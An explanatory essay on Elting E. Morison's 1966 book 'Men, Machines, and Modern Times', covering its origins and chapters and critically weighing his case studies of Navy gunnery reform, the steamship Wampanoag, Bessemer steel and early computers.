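# Elting E. Morison's "Men, Machines, and Modern Times" (1966): arguments and reception

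## What is the book, and how did it come to be written?

*Men, Machines, and Modern Times* (1966) is a collection of eight essays by Elting E. Morison (1909–1995), an American historian who spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT Press published it. The essays are about technological change and how people respond to it, including who brings a new machine into an organization, who resists it, and why. Most of the cases come from nineteenth-century America, such as a fast warship and the making of cheap steel. Two of the essays deal with the computer.

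The question behind all of them is whether man, having built an enormous apparatus to bring much of nature under control, "can now manage the imposing system he has created". *Engineering and Science* (1966), the magazine of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), quoted Morison's sentence in a notice of the book that November. Morison is gloomier in the last chapter, where he wonders whether the means of controlling nature have themselves become "an artificial environment of such complication that we cannot control it". The historian Thomas Hughes took that passage as the theme of his memorial talk on Morison, which was printed with two others in *Elting E. Morison* (Marx, Moses and Hughes, 1996).

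Morison assumed that inventions would keep coming, and he worried that they came too fast for people to absorb. Throughout the book he returns to the conflict between innovation and conservation, without siding entirely with innovation. Resistance to a better machine often looks stupid in his stories, but he thought it had a logic.

### Morison's career

By Elting Morison's own account, his thinking on the subject began with papers he found in a house where he spent a good part of his youth. The house had been built by his great-uncle, George Shattuck Morison (1842–1903), one of the foremost American bridge engineers of his day. The papers belonged to a work George had written in the 1890s, which was published as *The New Epoch as Developed by the Manufacture of Power* (1903), a book of 134 pages. George argued that humankind had learned to manufacture power on an unprecedented scale, and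 that this would bring "an era of destruction". Elting kept the forecast but attributed the destruction to the overproduction of change itself.

Morison came to write about machines through naval biography. In 1935 he married Anne Sims, the youngest daughter of Admiral William S. Sims, who as a junior officer around 1900 had campaigned to reform US Navy gunnery. Joan Goodbody writes in her biographical entry *Morison, Elting Elmore* that he wrote his first book, *Admiral Sims and the Modern American Navy*, at a family home in New Hampshire between 1937 and 1941. It appeared in 1942 and won a prize from the American Historical Association. Sims is also the hero of the best-known essay in *Men, Machines, and Modern Times*. Morison's relationship to his father-in-law may have influenced how he describes the men who opposed Sims, although he is candid about Sims's temper too.

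After four years in the Naval Reserve, Morison came to MIT in 1946 as an assistant professor of English. Three years later he was a principal author of the Lewis report, which in effect set MIT's plan for the postwar decades. Marx and colleagues record that Joel Moses, MIT's provost in 1995, credited much of the report's influence to the quality of Morison's prose. The report recommended a School of Humanities and Social Science and kept the rule that every undergraduate take one subject in those fields each term. From 1948 Morison also directed the project that published Theodore Roosevelt's letters in eight volumes. Sims had appealed to Roosevelt, then president, over the heads of the Navy Department, so Morison knew the gunnery quarrel from both men's perspectives.

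In 1950 Morison joined Project Troy, a summer study for the State Department in which physicists, engineers, psychologists and historians worked out how American broadcasts might reach the Russian public. He later remarked that it had not changed the course of history, but that it gave its members "the best possible liberal education for the world they were living in". In 1953 MIT made him professor of industrial history in its management school, where he directed a program on technological change. When the book came out, *Engineering and Science* gave his title as Sloan Fellows Professor of Management. *Professor Elting E. Morison dies at 85* (MIT News, 1995) dates his move to Yale to 1966, while Goodbody dates it to 1965. MIT brought him back in 1972, and he took charge of planning what became its Program in Science, Technology, and Society, a scheme he called, half in jest, "the New Jerusalem".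 Students in the program examine how scientific, technical and social factors affect one another.

In *Technology and the Human Dimension* (1985), an interview for Invention & Technology, Morison, then seventy-five, said that he had for years been a political historian of the period from 1789 to 1865, and that MIT turned him toward machines. He thought nobody could live there without noticing how much the work done there shaped the society outside. He named the study of naval gunnery as his first on technology, and said he had enjoyed its form: "I like the small case, the clean structure". Such a structure let him find most of the ways people respond to a machine and tell them apart.

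The recollection is slightly too simple. Four years before he began teaching at MIT, Morison had already described the resistance to the new gunnery in his biography of Sims. Teaching at MIT seems to have given him the reason to treat it as an example of something larger than a naval dispute.

### From a lecture to a book

According to the magazine *Engineering and Science*, Morison came to Caltech in 1950 to give a series of lectures at the Athenaeum, its faculty club, and the book "is the result". This is exactly right for one chapter, the lecture on gunnery, which the magazine printed in April 1950 as *A Case Study of Innovation* (Morison, 1950). C. F. Braun, of Alhambra, California, issued the lecture separately the same year, and the magazine's readers were still asking for reprints in 1966.

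The 1966 text follows the 1950 one closely, with small changes. Morison gives the usual firing range of the 1890s as about 2,800 yards in the magazine and about 1,600 in the book. The book's figure matches the range that both versions give for an actual target practice in 1899. Morison also let the chapter keep sounding like a talk, with reasons "that will occur to all of you" where the magazine has reasons "that will occur to everyone".

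The lecture also contains at least the beginnings of another chapter, on the Bessemer process, a way of making steel cheaply in bulk by blowing air through molten iron. Near the end of the lecture, Morison turns for a paragraph from the Navy to the American companies that adopted the process between 1864 and 1871. He offers this as a "primitive example" of the attachments he had found among naval officers.

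The magazine's claim seems too broad for the whole book. The book names only the gunnery lecture and says that it set the theme the other chapters develop, which is a weaker and more believable claim. The two chapters on the computer probably do not date from 1950, when hardly any organization owned one. They fit better with Morison's years in the management school after 1953, when technological change had become his job. Most likely, he gave a successful lecture and then gathered related essays around it over some fifteen years.

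### The eight chapters

The fiftieth-anniversary edition has the chapters in this order:

1. "Introductory observations, personal and otherwise": Morison describes the discovery of his great-uncle's papers and sets out the conflict between innovation and conservation.
2. "Gunfire at sea: a case study of innovation": the US Navy at first refuses continuous-aim firing, a method of gunnery in which the gunner keeps the sight and gun on the target throughout the ship's roll.
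3. "Data processing in a bureau drawer": Morison examines bureaucracy through the career of an Army officer with a gift for filing.
4. "The pertinence of the past in computing the future": starting from the German submarine campaign of March 1943, he asks what use history is to people who must decide, and what the computer might add.
5. "A little more on the computer": he sets the computer beside looms, engines and generators, and proposes experiments in which it would rework situations from the past.
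6. "Men and machinery": the Navy puts the steamship *Wampanoag* into service in the 1860s, and its officers object to the steam engine.
7. "'Almost the greatest invention'": Morison follows the Bessemer process from invention to an industry that fixed its prices.
8. "Some proposals": he recommends an "experimental society", which would try out innovations, keep some and reject others.

The third chapter centers on General Fred Crayton Ainsworth, an Army officer who made his name by collecting, filing and organizing paper. Morison begins with definitions of bureaucracy, then turns to what people associate with the word, such as paper work, impersonality, red tape and the people who spend their working lives among them. He concludes from Ainsworth's career that the real point of a bureaucracy is data processing, which explains why the chapter comes just before two essays on the computer. Morison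 argues that a bureaucracy looks for fixed and uniform solutions, and so works best in stable surroundings, which science and technology keep disturbing. The chapter describes the sort of office that is bound to keep clashing with new devices, as an office in Washington does in the gunnery chapter.

One of the book's cases, the difficulties that met the pasteurization of milk, has no chapter to itself. The publisher's description mentions it between the *Wampanoag* and Bessemer steel, which would suggest the sixth or seventh chapter. But the description does not follow the book's order (it leaves the computer until last), and the chapter summaries do not mention milk. Morison evidently used the case as a supporting example in an essay on another subject.

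### The small case

The story that opens the gunnery lecture shows Morison's way of working most clearly. Early in the Second World War the British, short of weapons, hitched some light field guns from the time of the Boer War to trucks and used them for coastal defense. Someone wanted the guns to fire faster and called in a time-and-motion expert, who filmed a crew of five in slow motion. Just before each shot, two of the men stopped and stood at attention for three seconds. The expert could not explain this, and at first neither could an old artillery colonel. After watching the film again, the colonel said, "They are holding the horses," though there had been no horses for years.

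Morison names no source for this story, adding only "true or not, and I am told it is true". He draws from it the general lesson that people respond to change by continuing their old habits, however little sense these now make. The gunnery essay also draws general lessons from a single case, but at length and with documents. Morison says he had noticed how little anyone had studied the process of change, though psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists had recently begun to. He therefore set out to examine one change in one society, asking how the new device came about, who introduced it, who resisted it, where and why friction arose, and whether anything could be done about it.

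Morison gave two reasons for choosing a navy. First, a navy is "not unlike a society that has been placed under laboratory ..." It is small, strictly ordered, and seldom reached by chance outside influences, so an observer can see what a change dislocates. Second, the change he studied rested on mechanical devices, which stay the same throughout a dispute. Morison could state precisely what a gun sight was, whatever the officers in Washington said about continuous-aim firing. A historian tracing the reception of Marxism or of Freud, by contrast, has to deal with a doctrine that each side distorts to suit its needs.

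After telling the story, Morison reduces it to five points and then draws a broader claim from it. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval strategist, had held that no military service should or can reform itself. Morison observes that military organizations are societies, more rigid and tightly knit than most, and asks what follows if one reads Mahan's sentence as "No society can reform itself". This leads to his hope for an "adaptive society", a phrase he borrowed, meaning one that readily adopts useful change without losing its continuity or integrity.

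Morison could not rerun events with one thing changed, as a chemist can in a laboratory. The Navy gave him a clear view of resistance to change, but the features that made it clear, especially rank and isolation, may also have made the resistance fiercer than it would be in a business or a town. He partly concedes this when he calls military organizations more rigid than other communities. His paragraph on steel partly answers the objection, because there he finds the same attachment to familiar ways among skilled workmen in a competitive industry. Two cases are still few for a claim about societies in general, and Morison offered his remedies in 1950 as "only the most tentative and provisional answers".

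## Why did the US Navy resist better gunnery and a faster steamship?

### Aiming a gun on a rolling ship

Naval guns were hard to aim because they rolled with the ship. Morison explains that before 1898, a gun pointer guessed the distance to the target, turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to the angle for that distance, and left it there. The pointer then looked along open sights, like those on a small rifle, and waited for the ship's roll to bring them onto the target.

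The roll therefore set the rate of fire. It also made accuracy depend on how well each pointer allowed for his own reaction time. He had to decide to fire slightly before his sights came onto the target, and how early differed from man to man. A good pointer learned the right allowance through long practice, which is why Morison calls him "an individual artist".

In 1898 Percy Scott, captain of the British cruiser HMS *Scylla*, noticed that one pointer was doing better than the rest while his crews shot badly in a rough sea. Without realizing it, the man was working his elevating wheel back and forth to follow the target. Scott made three changes so that every pointer could learn to do the same. He altered the gear ratio so that the wheel moved the barrel fast enough to cancel the ship's roll. He remounted the telescope sight so that the recoil wouldn't drive the eyepiece into the pointer's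 eye. For daily practice, he rigged a small target at the muzzle. A crank moved the target up and down while the pointer followed it and shot at it with a small rifle fixed in the breech.

With this method, called continuous-aim firing, the sights were always on the target, so the pointer's reaction time hardly mattered and he could fire as soon as his crew had loaded. Scott's achievement was to combine the main parts, all of which others had invented. Rifled guns had been on ships for at least forty years, the elevating gear was as old as the guns, and the telescope sight had been at sea for several years.

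### Sims's thirteen reports

William Sims, then an American lieutenant, met Scott on the China Station in 1900 and learned the system from him. He modified the gear on his own ship with Scott's help, and within a few months his crews were making remarkable scores. Over two years he sent Washington thirteen official reports, in which he gave the scores of Scott's ships and his own, described the equipment and training, and explained why most American gear would need changing first. The elevating gear was often too stiff and slow to follow the ship's roll, and the few telescope sights had cross wires so thick that they hid the target.

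Morison divides Washington's response to Sims's reports into three stages. In the first, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for guns and their equipment, and the Bureau of Navigation, which assigned officers to their posts, did not reply. They filed the reports and forgot them, and cockroaches ate parts of some. Sims then used deliberately shocking language to make the reports dangerous to ignore, and sent copies to other officers in the fleet.

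That led to the second stage, rebuttal. The chief of the Bureau of Ordnance replied that American equipment was as good as British, so any fault must lie with the men, whose training was the responsibility of the ships' officers. He also said that continuous-aim firing was impossible. In a test at the Washington Navy Yard, five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not move it fast enough to compensate for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. Morison concedes that the two navies' standard equipment differed little, but Scott's ships carried better equipment than the standard. Some American ships were already using continuous-aim firing, which the bureau had calculated to be impossible.

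The test was misleading because it was done on solid ground at the Navy Yard. Suppose a ship has rolled through an angle *s*, and the crew has turned the gun through an angle *g* relative to the deck. The barrel's direction in space is then *s* + *g*. Turning a balanced barrel takes a force proportional to its inertia and to the acceleration of *s* + *g*. On land *s* is always zero, so the men had to start, stop and reverse a gun weighing several tons. At sea the gun pointer tries to keep *s* + *g* constant, so its acceleration is zero and the barrel's own inertia holds it steady while the ship turns around it. The crew only has to overcome friction in the gears and any imbalance in the gun. Sims's complaints about stiff gear suggest that friction could still be considerable, but overcoming it is a much smaller task than the one the bureau measured. Morison calls the experiments "ingeniously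 contrived", which hints at a trick, but he offers no evidence of one, and an engineer could have made the mistake honestly.

The third stage was name-calling. Official endorsements on the reports called Sims a crack-brained egotist and a falsifier of evidence. Sims had invited some of this; he told a friend, "I want scalps or nothing." He finally bypassed his superiors and wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice.

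### How much did gunnery improve?

Morison writes that gunnery accuracy in the two navies rose "about 3000 per cent in six years", and immediately admits that the figure is little more than an indication of a great increase. Taken literally, it means gunnery became thirty-one times as accurate, but he never shows how the figure was calculated.

Morison reports that in the Spanish-American War of 1898, American ships fired about 9,500 shots and made 121 hits, or 1.3 percent. The thirty-one-fold improvement he claims would raise that to about 39 percent, but he gives no hit rate from a later battle for comparison. He also reports that in 1899, five ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship and made two hits in total, or 0.08 hits per ship per minute. Six years later, one gunner made fifteen hits in one minute at the same range. By those numbers, the improvement is nearly 190-fold,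 about six times what Morison claims.

The comparison is unfair because it sets the average of five ships against what was presumably one of the best scores in the fleet. It also counts hits per minute, which rise with faster loading as well as better aim. The gunner's target was large, at 75 by 25 feet, but half of his hits fell inside a 50-inch square, so he was aiming well.

British results for a whole fleet are a better comparison. A report of about 1902 in the collection Maritime History of the Great Lakes covers the 1901 prize firing, in which forty-eight ships steamed at twelve knots and fired their six-inch guns at a target 20 feet by 16, nearly a mile away. They averaged almost two hits per gun per minute. The average British gun therefore hit nearly twenty-five times as often as an entire American ship had in 1899, and the gap per gun must have been wider. The navies and targets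 differ, so this comparison can't confirm Morison's percentage, but it suggests that the improvement was about as large as he says and extended well beyond a few exceptional gunners.

Critics already disputed whether target scores meant anything in battle. *Training Ranges and Long Range Firing*, a 1904 U.S. Naval Institute article probably written by Sims himself, describes the conditions of the annual practice. Ships fired in fair weather, at a set speed, along a line of buoys, and at ranges of 1,400 to 1,600 yards. Critics called this "trick shooting". The article argues that the practice was meant to test only aiming, and that the pointer should leave the range to officers better placed to find it. In one trial, about thirty observers, a third of them experienced officers, estimated distances by eye. At 1,193 yards, their estimates differed by as much as 1,200 yards when the ships lay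 broadside on and 2,400 yards when they lay end-on.

Errors of that size mattered more as ranges grew. At 1,200 yards, a six-inch gun's range setting could be off by about 260 yards and the shot would still hit a target 20 feet high. At 6,000 yards, the margin was 20 yards. The new gear and sights dealt with the ship's roll, but finding the range remained a separate problem, so Morison exaggerates when he writes that they "eliminated the major uncertainties in gunfire at sea".

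### Was it a way of life?

Morison lists some obvious reasons for Washington's resistance. Sims was a junior officer 8,000 miles away, he was criticizing equipment to the men who had designed it, and the Navy had just won a war with the old gunnery. But Morison thinks the most important reason is that a navy is a society as well as a fighting force, and builds its routines, ranks and loyalties around its weapons. Officers who sense that a new weapon will upset these arrangements are right. After 1903 the gunnery officer, whom nobody had taken very seriously, became one of the most powerful men on a ship, and promotions soon reflected this. Ship design and fleet tactics changed too. On this view, the men in Washington were protecting their way of life, and only an outsider, Roosevelt, could break the deadlock.

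This is hard to test, because Morison allows that the officers may not have recognized the feeling themselves. What happened to gunnery officers after 1903 shows that the reform had social effects, but not that anyone in Washington foresaw them in 1901. The bureau's replies fit a narrower motive just as well, which is that it was defending equipment it had designed.

The earlier history of the telescope sight supports the narrower motive. Morison contrasts its inventor, Bradley Fiske, with Sims. He says that Fiske's captain condemned the sight in 1892 and that Fiske, who enjoyed designing things more than fighting for them, moved on to a range finder. Fiske printed the official letters in an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1909), and they differ from Morison's account. The captain did report that the sight was "of no value on board ship", but Fiske then went around him to the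 Bureau of Ordnance, which agreed to his request for ten more shots. He fired five that September, putting three holes in the target before the fourth shot at it knocked it down. The bureau called the results promising and asked where it could buy two sets.

Fiske kept working on his telescopic sight for years. In 1893 a board of officers on the *San Francisco* liked the sight, but the shock of firing had bent one of its shafts. Another board found in 1894 that it was plainly superior to open sights, although each shot still knocked the range setting out of place. Fiske wrote the article to claim credit for himself and the American Navy over the British, so his commentary calls for some caution, but other men wrote the letters and board reports. These show the Bureau of Ordnance encouraging a gunnery reform while officers at sea resisted it. One officer, asked to look through the telescope,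 said that it made sighting harder. The bureau seems to have welcomed new devices from inventors but resisted when Sims told it that its existing devices were bad.

Fiske had not invented continuous-aim firing; his pointer still waited for the roll to bring the cross wires onto the target. But the idea of taking the personal knack out of gunnery was in print before Scott's discovery. In 1896 the U.S. Naval Institute's *Telescopic Sights Guns* argued in the officers' own journal for a line of sight "totally independent of the personality of the gun captain".

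Sims had help from other officers. Tom Hone's review *A WWI Naval Officer's Story* (2013) finds Morison's earlier biography of Sims too centered on its hero, with too little on Fiske and other contemporaries. Rear Admiral George Remey, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, made sure that Sims's papers reached Washington and, according to a U.S. Naval Institute blog post, let him study and report on whatever he liked. Sims consulted a fellow officer, Albert Key, before writing to Roosevelt. Rear Admiral Henry Taylor, a known reformer and by then chief of the Bureau of Navigation, arranged Sims's appointment as inspector. Morison names that bureau as one of the two that had ignored Sims's reports.

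The post of Inspector of Target Practice existed before Sims held it. *Laying the Groundwork for Sims* (Blackley, 2023) identifies Albert Niblack as the first Inspector and a driving force behind the Navy's modernization, though Sims got the fame. A notice in Maritime History of the Great Lakes dates Niblack's appointment to 1901, the year before Sims came home. Roosevelt was also less of an outsider than he would have to be for Morison's argument to work. As Assistant Secretary of the Navy in 1897 and 1898, he read and admired the reports Sims sent as naval attaché in Paris.

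The historian Trent Hone has taken the revision furthest. His book on the Navy between 1898 and 1945, as summarized in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Learning War* (2018), treats the service as a complex adaptive system, able to reorganize itself as circumstances changed. In his account, the Navy moved during this period from apprenticeship at sea to professional schooling and systematic innovation. According to *A Break in the Clouds* (2024), which draws on Hone's work, the shift began before the end of the nineteenth century, helped by the founding of the Naval Institute and its journal.

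This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that no military service can reform itself. By 1901 the Navy had an official in charge of target practice, a journal in which officers argued about sights, and admirals who would protect a troublesome lieutenant. Even with all of these in place, the Bureau of Ordnance rejected the method because of a faulty test, and Sims needed the president's help. Morison's account of the rebuttals stands up well, but the Navy's internal support for reform undercuts his picture of a closed society forced open from outside.

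### The *Wampanoag*

The ship in "Men and machinery" belongs to an earlier generation. In 1863, during the Civil War and with a war against Britain possible, the Navy's chief engineer, Benjamin Isherwood, proposed a class of very fast steamers to hunt British merchant ships. A U.S. Naval Institute article on the *Wampanoag* describes a ship 335 feet long and only 45 wide, too narrow to carry a large spread of sail. The other bureaus in the Navy Department protested, but Isherwood won over the secretary of the Navy and built her.

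Isherwood also had to defend his engine design against Edward Dickerson, a civilian with friends in Congress. Dickerson believed that steam expands like a perfect gas, so a small amount let into the cylinder early in the stroke would be enough to drive the piston. Isherwood had spent about ten years measuring real engines and knew that the engines needed more, so he let steam in for two-thirds of the stroke. Dickerson won a contract to build the engines for a rival ship, the *Idaho*, which was supposed to make 15 knots but reached only 8.27.

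In its 1868 trials, the *Wampanoag* averaged 16.6 knots for 38 hours and reached a top speed of 17.75 knots, about three knots faster than any other seagoing ship had managed. The officers who conducted the trials reported that no screw steamer in the world equaled it "for speed or economy".

A year later a board under Admiral Louis Goldsborough judged the *Wampanoag* unfit to be a warship. It said her engine had power but none of the other qualities a warship's engine required. It also objected to her hull, her sails, her coal bunkers and the weight of her machinery, and wanted to take out four of her eight boilers and fit a smaller propeller that would drag less under sail. The Navy removed the boilers and renamed her *Florida*. She saw little service and never came near her old speed again, and the Navy sold her in 1885.

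Morison thought the board was defending a way of life as well as its engineering opinions. Its members had complained that tending a steamer's fires would not make sailors in the way that handling sails had. Although they were wrong about the ship, he believed they had understood that people must adapt their lives to a powerful machine and gradually lose the skills it doesn't require.

A simpler defense of the board is that coal was expensive, Congress was cutting the budget, and the Navy had no coaling stations in the Far East, where American trade most needed protection. A ship that had to cross the Pacific and stay there needed sails. The *Wampanoag* was also cramped. John Lienhard, in the University of Houston's *More on Steam Warships*, points out that her narrow hull left little room for anything except engines, boilers and coal. The Navy said it took out the boilers to make space for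 coal, stores and the crew. The two boards may have reached opposite verdicts on economy because the men at the trials had in mind a fast Atlantic passage, while Goldsborough's board was thinking of years of peacetime cruising.

The practical case doesn't excuse everything in the report. The board wrongly claimed that the four superheating boilers were useless and that a smaller propeller would not slow the ship. It also said the ship showed the value of "consulting, instead of ignoring, experienced naval minds", which sounds like a grudge against Isherwood. The Naval Institute article accepts the board's point about coal but still finds it hard to read the findings without seeing personal animosity.

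Lance Buhl's "Mariners and Machines" (1974), a study of the Navy's resistance to new technology from 1865 to 1869, places the grudge within a wider contest between line officers, who commanded ships, and engineers, who belonged to the staff and had traditionally ranked below them. Buhl attributed much of the resistance to this contest. The Civil War had brought engineers money, numbers and a bureau of their own, and judging an engineer's ship was also part of the dispute over who ran the Navy.

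William McBride's *Technological Change and the United States Navy, 1865–1945* (2000) makes a similar argument about a longer period. As FitzSimonds (2002) summarizes it in a review, the Navy's culture formed around its largest warships, and senior officers resisted any technology that might make those ships obsolete or give power to people with different skills. This account keeps Morison's idea of a society built around its weapons, but the officers are protecting their authority more than a familiar way of living. It fits the *Wampanoag* very well but gunnery less well, because continuous-aim firing made the battleship more valuable. That may be one reason the Navy adopted the new method so quickly once Sims was assigned to teach it.

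Morison returned to the *Wampanoag* in a late essay, republished online as American Heritage's *Inventing a Modern Navy* (2025). He still describes officers clinging to sail, and cites a regulation requiring captains to explain in the logbook, in red ink, why they had started their engines. But his main explanation is that the Navy laid up the ship because "no one knew what to do with her in time of peace". Nobody had settled whether the fleet was for protecting harbors, raiding commerce or showing the flag, so nobody could say what made a good warship. This explanation allows a larger role for the price of coal and the lack of coaling stations than one about officers defending their way of life.

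## What did Morison conclude from steel-making and computers about living with constant change?

### Steel made with air

Morison used steel-making as a case outside the Navy, in a trade where firms competed for customers and the purpose was fairly plain, since railroads wanted rails that lasted. TIME's *Bessemer Eye* (1939) explains that railroads used iron until about 1870 because making steel in quantity cost too much. ExplorePAHistory's *Waves of Technology* puts the price of imported British steel rails at $160 a ton, twice that of iron ones.

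The difficulty was that pig iron, which a blast furnace makes from ore, holds about 4 percent carbon, along with some silicon and manganese. A foundry can cast pig iron, but that much carbon makes it too brittle to hammer or roll into rails. Steel holds well under 1 percent carbon. In the 1850s the English inventor Henry Bessemer set out to make steel cheaply, fast and in bulk. American Scientist's *Bessemer's Volcano and the Birth of Steel* connects this aim with Britain's being at war. In 1856 Bessemer described his process to a scientific meeting under the title "The Manufacture of Iron without Fuel".

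Workers pour several tons of molten pig iron into a converter, a pear-shaped vessel with holes in the bottom, and blow cold air up through the metal. Although the air is cold, its oxygen burns the silicon and then the carbon in the iron, which gives off enough heat to make the metal hotter without any other fuel. The silicon ends up in the slag, and the carbon leaves as a gas that flames at the converter's mouth. After perhaps a quarter of an hour the carbon is nearly gone, the flame drops, and the man in charge stops the blast. The metal now has too little carbon and too much oxygen, so the workers add an iron alloy rich in manganese and carbon. The manganese takes up the oxygen, and the carbon turns the metal into steel. Then they pour it into molds.

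The man at the converter needed an experienced eye to know when to stop the blast, much as the gun pointer before 1898 relied on a personal sense of timing. This need for experience helps explain why American firms wanted men who had already done the work in Britain.

Morison's chapter on the Bessemer process, "Almost the greatest invention", ends with an American steel industry that fixed its prices. The engineer he most admired in it was Alexander Holley (1832–1882), who negotiated the purchase of the American rights to the process. In the 1985 interview with Invention & Technology, Morison described Holley as a Brown graduate and former newspaperman who learned, while working for a railroad journal, how quickly iron rails wore out. Holley saw that the converter was only one part of making a rail. He planned the converter, the blooming mill (which squeezes ingots into thick bars), the rail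 mill and the transport between them as one closed system.

Holley's achievement was much like Percy Scott's in gunnery, since both men combined existing equipment. Holley also wondered what steel meant to society, which is probably part of why Morison liked him.

The industry later became less inventive. When the rail companies saw they were falling behind in new methods, they hired Holley as a confidential agent to tour Europe every year and report on what he saw. Morison told the magazine that from about 1880 demand grew so steadily that a steel company had little to worry about except increasing production. Bill Jones, one of Andrew Carnegie's best engineers, thought it possible that "these damned chemists are going to ruin the steel business".

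### Why did Cambria pull ahead?

In his 1950 lecture, Morison compared the workmen at ten American companies that took up the Bessemer steel process between 1864 and 1871. Nine imported British workmen who knew the process, while the tenth, the Cambria company in Pennsylvania, trained local farm boys. The nine did better at first, but by the end of the 1870s Cambria was far ahead of all its competitors.

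Morison's explanation is that the process kept changing. The British workmen felt secure in the techniques they had brought with them and resented every change, while the farm boys had no craft traditions to defend and adapted happily. He gives no output figures and names no source. He also dates the steady refinement to between 1864 and 1871, several years before the lead it is supposed to explain.

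Cambria had other advantages. John Fritz had developed the three-high rail mill there in the 1850s. Its three rolls are stacked so a bar can go forward between the lower pair and come back between the upper pair, which saves hauling it around for each pass. ExplorePAHistory reports that mills of this design could soon roll as much iron as the furnacemen could supply, and that Cambria was also a pioneer in rolling steel rails. After more than ten years of mechanized rolling, the company presumably already had good managers and railroad customers, regardless of who tended its converters.

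Holley's role both supports and weakens Morison's argument. Morison said in 1985 that Holley was the architect of nine of the first ten steel-rail companies, and that the one he didn't design failed. If these are the ten companies of the lecture, Cambria must have been one of Holley's. Most of its rivals then had works by the same designer, which supports Morison by making it harder to credit Cambria's lead to a better layout. But Cambria made its first Bessemer steel only in 1871, at the end of the period, so it could have benefited from whatever Holley had learned on earlier plants. The late start could also be a more ordinary reason for the early superiority of the firms with British labor, since some of them had been making steel for years.

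Morison doesn't attempt a fair test, which would compare plants of about the same age and design, some with British crews and some without. The attitudes he describes may well have contributed to Cambria's success, but the example can't show how much.

The British workmen may also have had better reasons than habit for resisting. They sold their skill, and a change that let a farm boy do the job after brief training lowered its price. Morison writes of the "rituals and traditions" of their craft but does not mention wages.

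### Limited identification

Morison used the steel example because he thought it showed, like the Navy's quarrel over gunnery, that people get part of their security and satisfaction from attaching themselves to something. In the Navy, as Morison saw it, some officers were attached to their own equipment, others to an inherited way of life, and Sims and his allies to rebellion. All of them supposedly served national defense, but each group was loyal to one part of that work. Morison calls these attachments limited identifications.

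Morison is unusually hard on the rebels, considering that he thought they were right. They sincerely wanted guns that shot straighter, but they also wanted to beat their opponents. They argued for an improvement that everyone should have welcomed, but did it so militantly that "self-respecting men could not capitulate without appearing either weak or wrong".

Morison's first remedy is to enlarge what people identify with. Any group that exists for a purpose, such as a family, factory or school, should define its "grand object" and make sure every member knows it. A shared aim might then hold the smaller loyalties together and make people readier to accept a change that serves it. His model is Cambria, where he says the farm boys were apparently more interested in making steel than in preserving any particular way of making it.

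The farm boys are weak evidence for this. They knew no older way of making steel, so they had nothing to give up, whether or not they cared about the company's purpose. A manager might just as well conclude from Morison's evidence that it is better to hire beginners. The advantage of hiring them would not last, because after ten years at the converters the farm boys would have habits of their own.

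Morison has the group define the grand object "for itself", which is easy to imagine in a small family. In a steel company, the owners would define it, and they would probably choose cheap rails and good profits. A workman who wanted a secure, well-paid trade would have little reason to change his mind unless the company offered him a share of the gain.

People who agree on an aim can still disagree about how to achieve it. The Bureau of Ordnance wanted accurate guns as much as Sims did, and a better test of continuous-aim firing would have done more good than a reminder about national defense. In the case of the *Wampanoag*, nobody had settled what the peacetime Navy was for. A grand object would have helped, but the officers would first have had to argue over what it should be.

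Resistance to change can also be partly right. Morison's book discusses the resistance to pasteurization, which heats milk enough to kill dangerous germs. Some American opponents in the decades around 1900 argued that heating would let careless dairies sell dirty milk. Pasteurization saved many lives, so this objection didn't justify going without it, but it was a good reason to keep inspecting the dairies. A city that dismissed the objection as attachment to old ways would have missed that reason.

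### The adaptive society

Morison's second, more ambitious remedy is that if people must identify with something, they might identify with the process of adapting. He suggests that a society could then draw its security from "the wise and creative accommodation to change itself" and feel less attached to any particular thing it had produced. His examples range from a bathroom fixture to a fixed definition of the Constitution.

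Morison used "adaptive" to mean both resilient enough to take up useful change without losing continuity or integrity and able to make the most of what is at hand, as Scott did. He thought Americans in 1950 did not fully have either quality. They encouraged invention and were then appalled by the results, and they looked for safety in outdated conventions, physical safeguards, or letting the state make their decisions.

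Making the most of what is at hand depends partly on luck. Scott had been thinking about gunnery for two or three years before he came upon the method by chance. Morison compares this with Horace Walpole's story of the princes of Serendip, who made discoveries while searching for something else. Scott's luck led to a discovery only because his mind was prepared and the necessary parts already existed around him. Morison thought schools hid this by teaching finished ideas instead of how people arrive at them. One of his classes, reading Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks, dismissed Leonardo because he seemed to know no more mechanics than a modern Vermont farmer.

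The Constitution is a difficult case for the proposal to prefer process to product. A constitution is itself a process, a set of rules by which people who disagree can make changes peacefully, and it works because those rules are harder to alter than ordinary laws. People may accept more change elsewhere if they are confident that a few things will stay the same. Morison partly recognizes this when he asks how far anyone should tamper with attachments that give people much of their security.

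Morison's historical models are not entirely encouraging. He names the early Roman republic, Italy around 1500 and Elizabethan England as societies that seized new opportunities while keeping what was useful in their heritage. But the early Romans were famous for revering ancestral custom, and the inventive Italians did not have the serenity that Morison hoped an adaptive society would enjoy. Italy produced superb art and engineering while foreign armies fought over it, and several of its states lost their independence.

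### The computer

By the 1960s the computer was an obvious candidate for the next great change to disrupt settled habits. MIT's management school, where Morison taught, sponsored a lecture series on the subject in the spring of 1961 for the Institute's centennial. *Computers and the world of the future* (Greenberger, 1962) collects the lectures.

Much of the public argument in those years was about jobs. In April 1961 the trade magazine Computers and Automation printed an exchange between Victor Paschkis, an engineering professor at Columbia, and the consultant John Diebold. Paschkis argued that firms automate almost entirely to save labor. He thought a country would have to produce more, or cut working hours without cutting pay, to avoid lasting unemployment, and he doubted that people knew what to do with the leisure they already had. Diebold replied that automation also improved quality,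 saved factory space and prepared information for managers faster. He blamed unemployment on slow economic growth.

Morison's two chapters on computers are closer to Diebold's point about information. In them he treats the computer, like history, as something that might help people who must make decisions, and in the second he suggests using it to rework situations from the past.

This appeals to historians because they cannot rerun events. With a computer model of the Atlantic convoys of March 1943, for example, a historian could vary the number of escorts or the size of a convoy and calculate the losses each time. The actual losses would provide one check on the model. But a model can reproduce the one known outcome for the wrong reasons and then mislead its users about all the others, so the experiments would be only as good as the historian's understanding of which factors mattered.

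Morison still cautiously favored such work twenty years later. Invention & Technology asked him about Jay Forrester, an MIT colleague who had invented an important kind of computer memory and then built models of industries and whole societies. Morison called the models "instruments of learning" that might in time help people plan, but warned that nobody had fully refined them.

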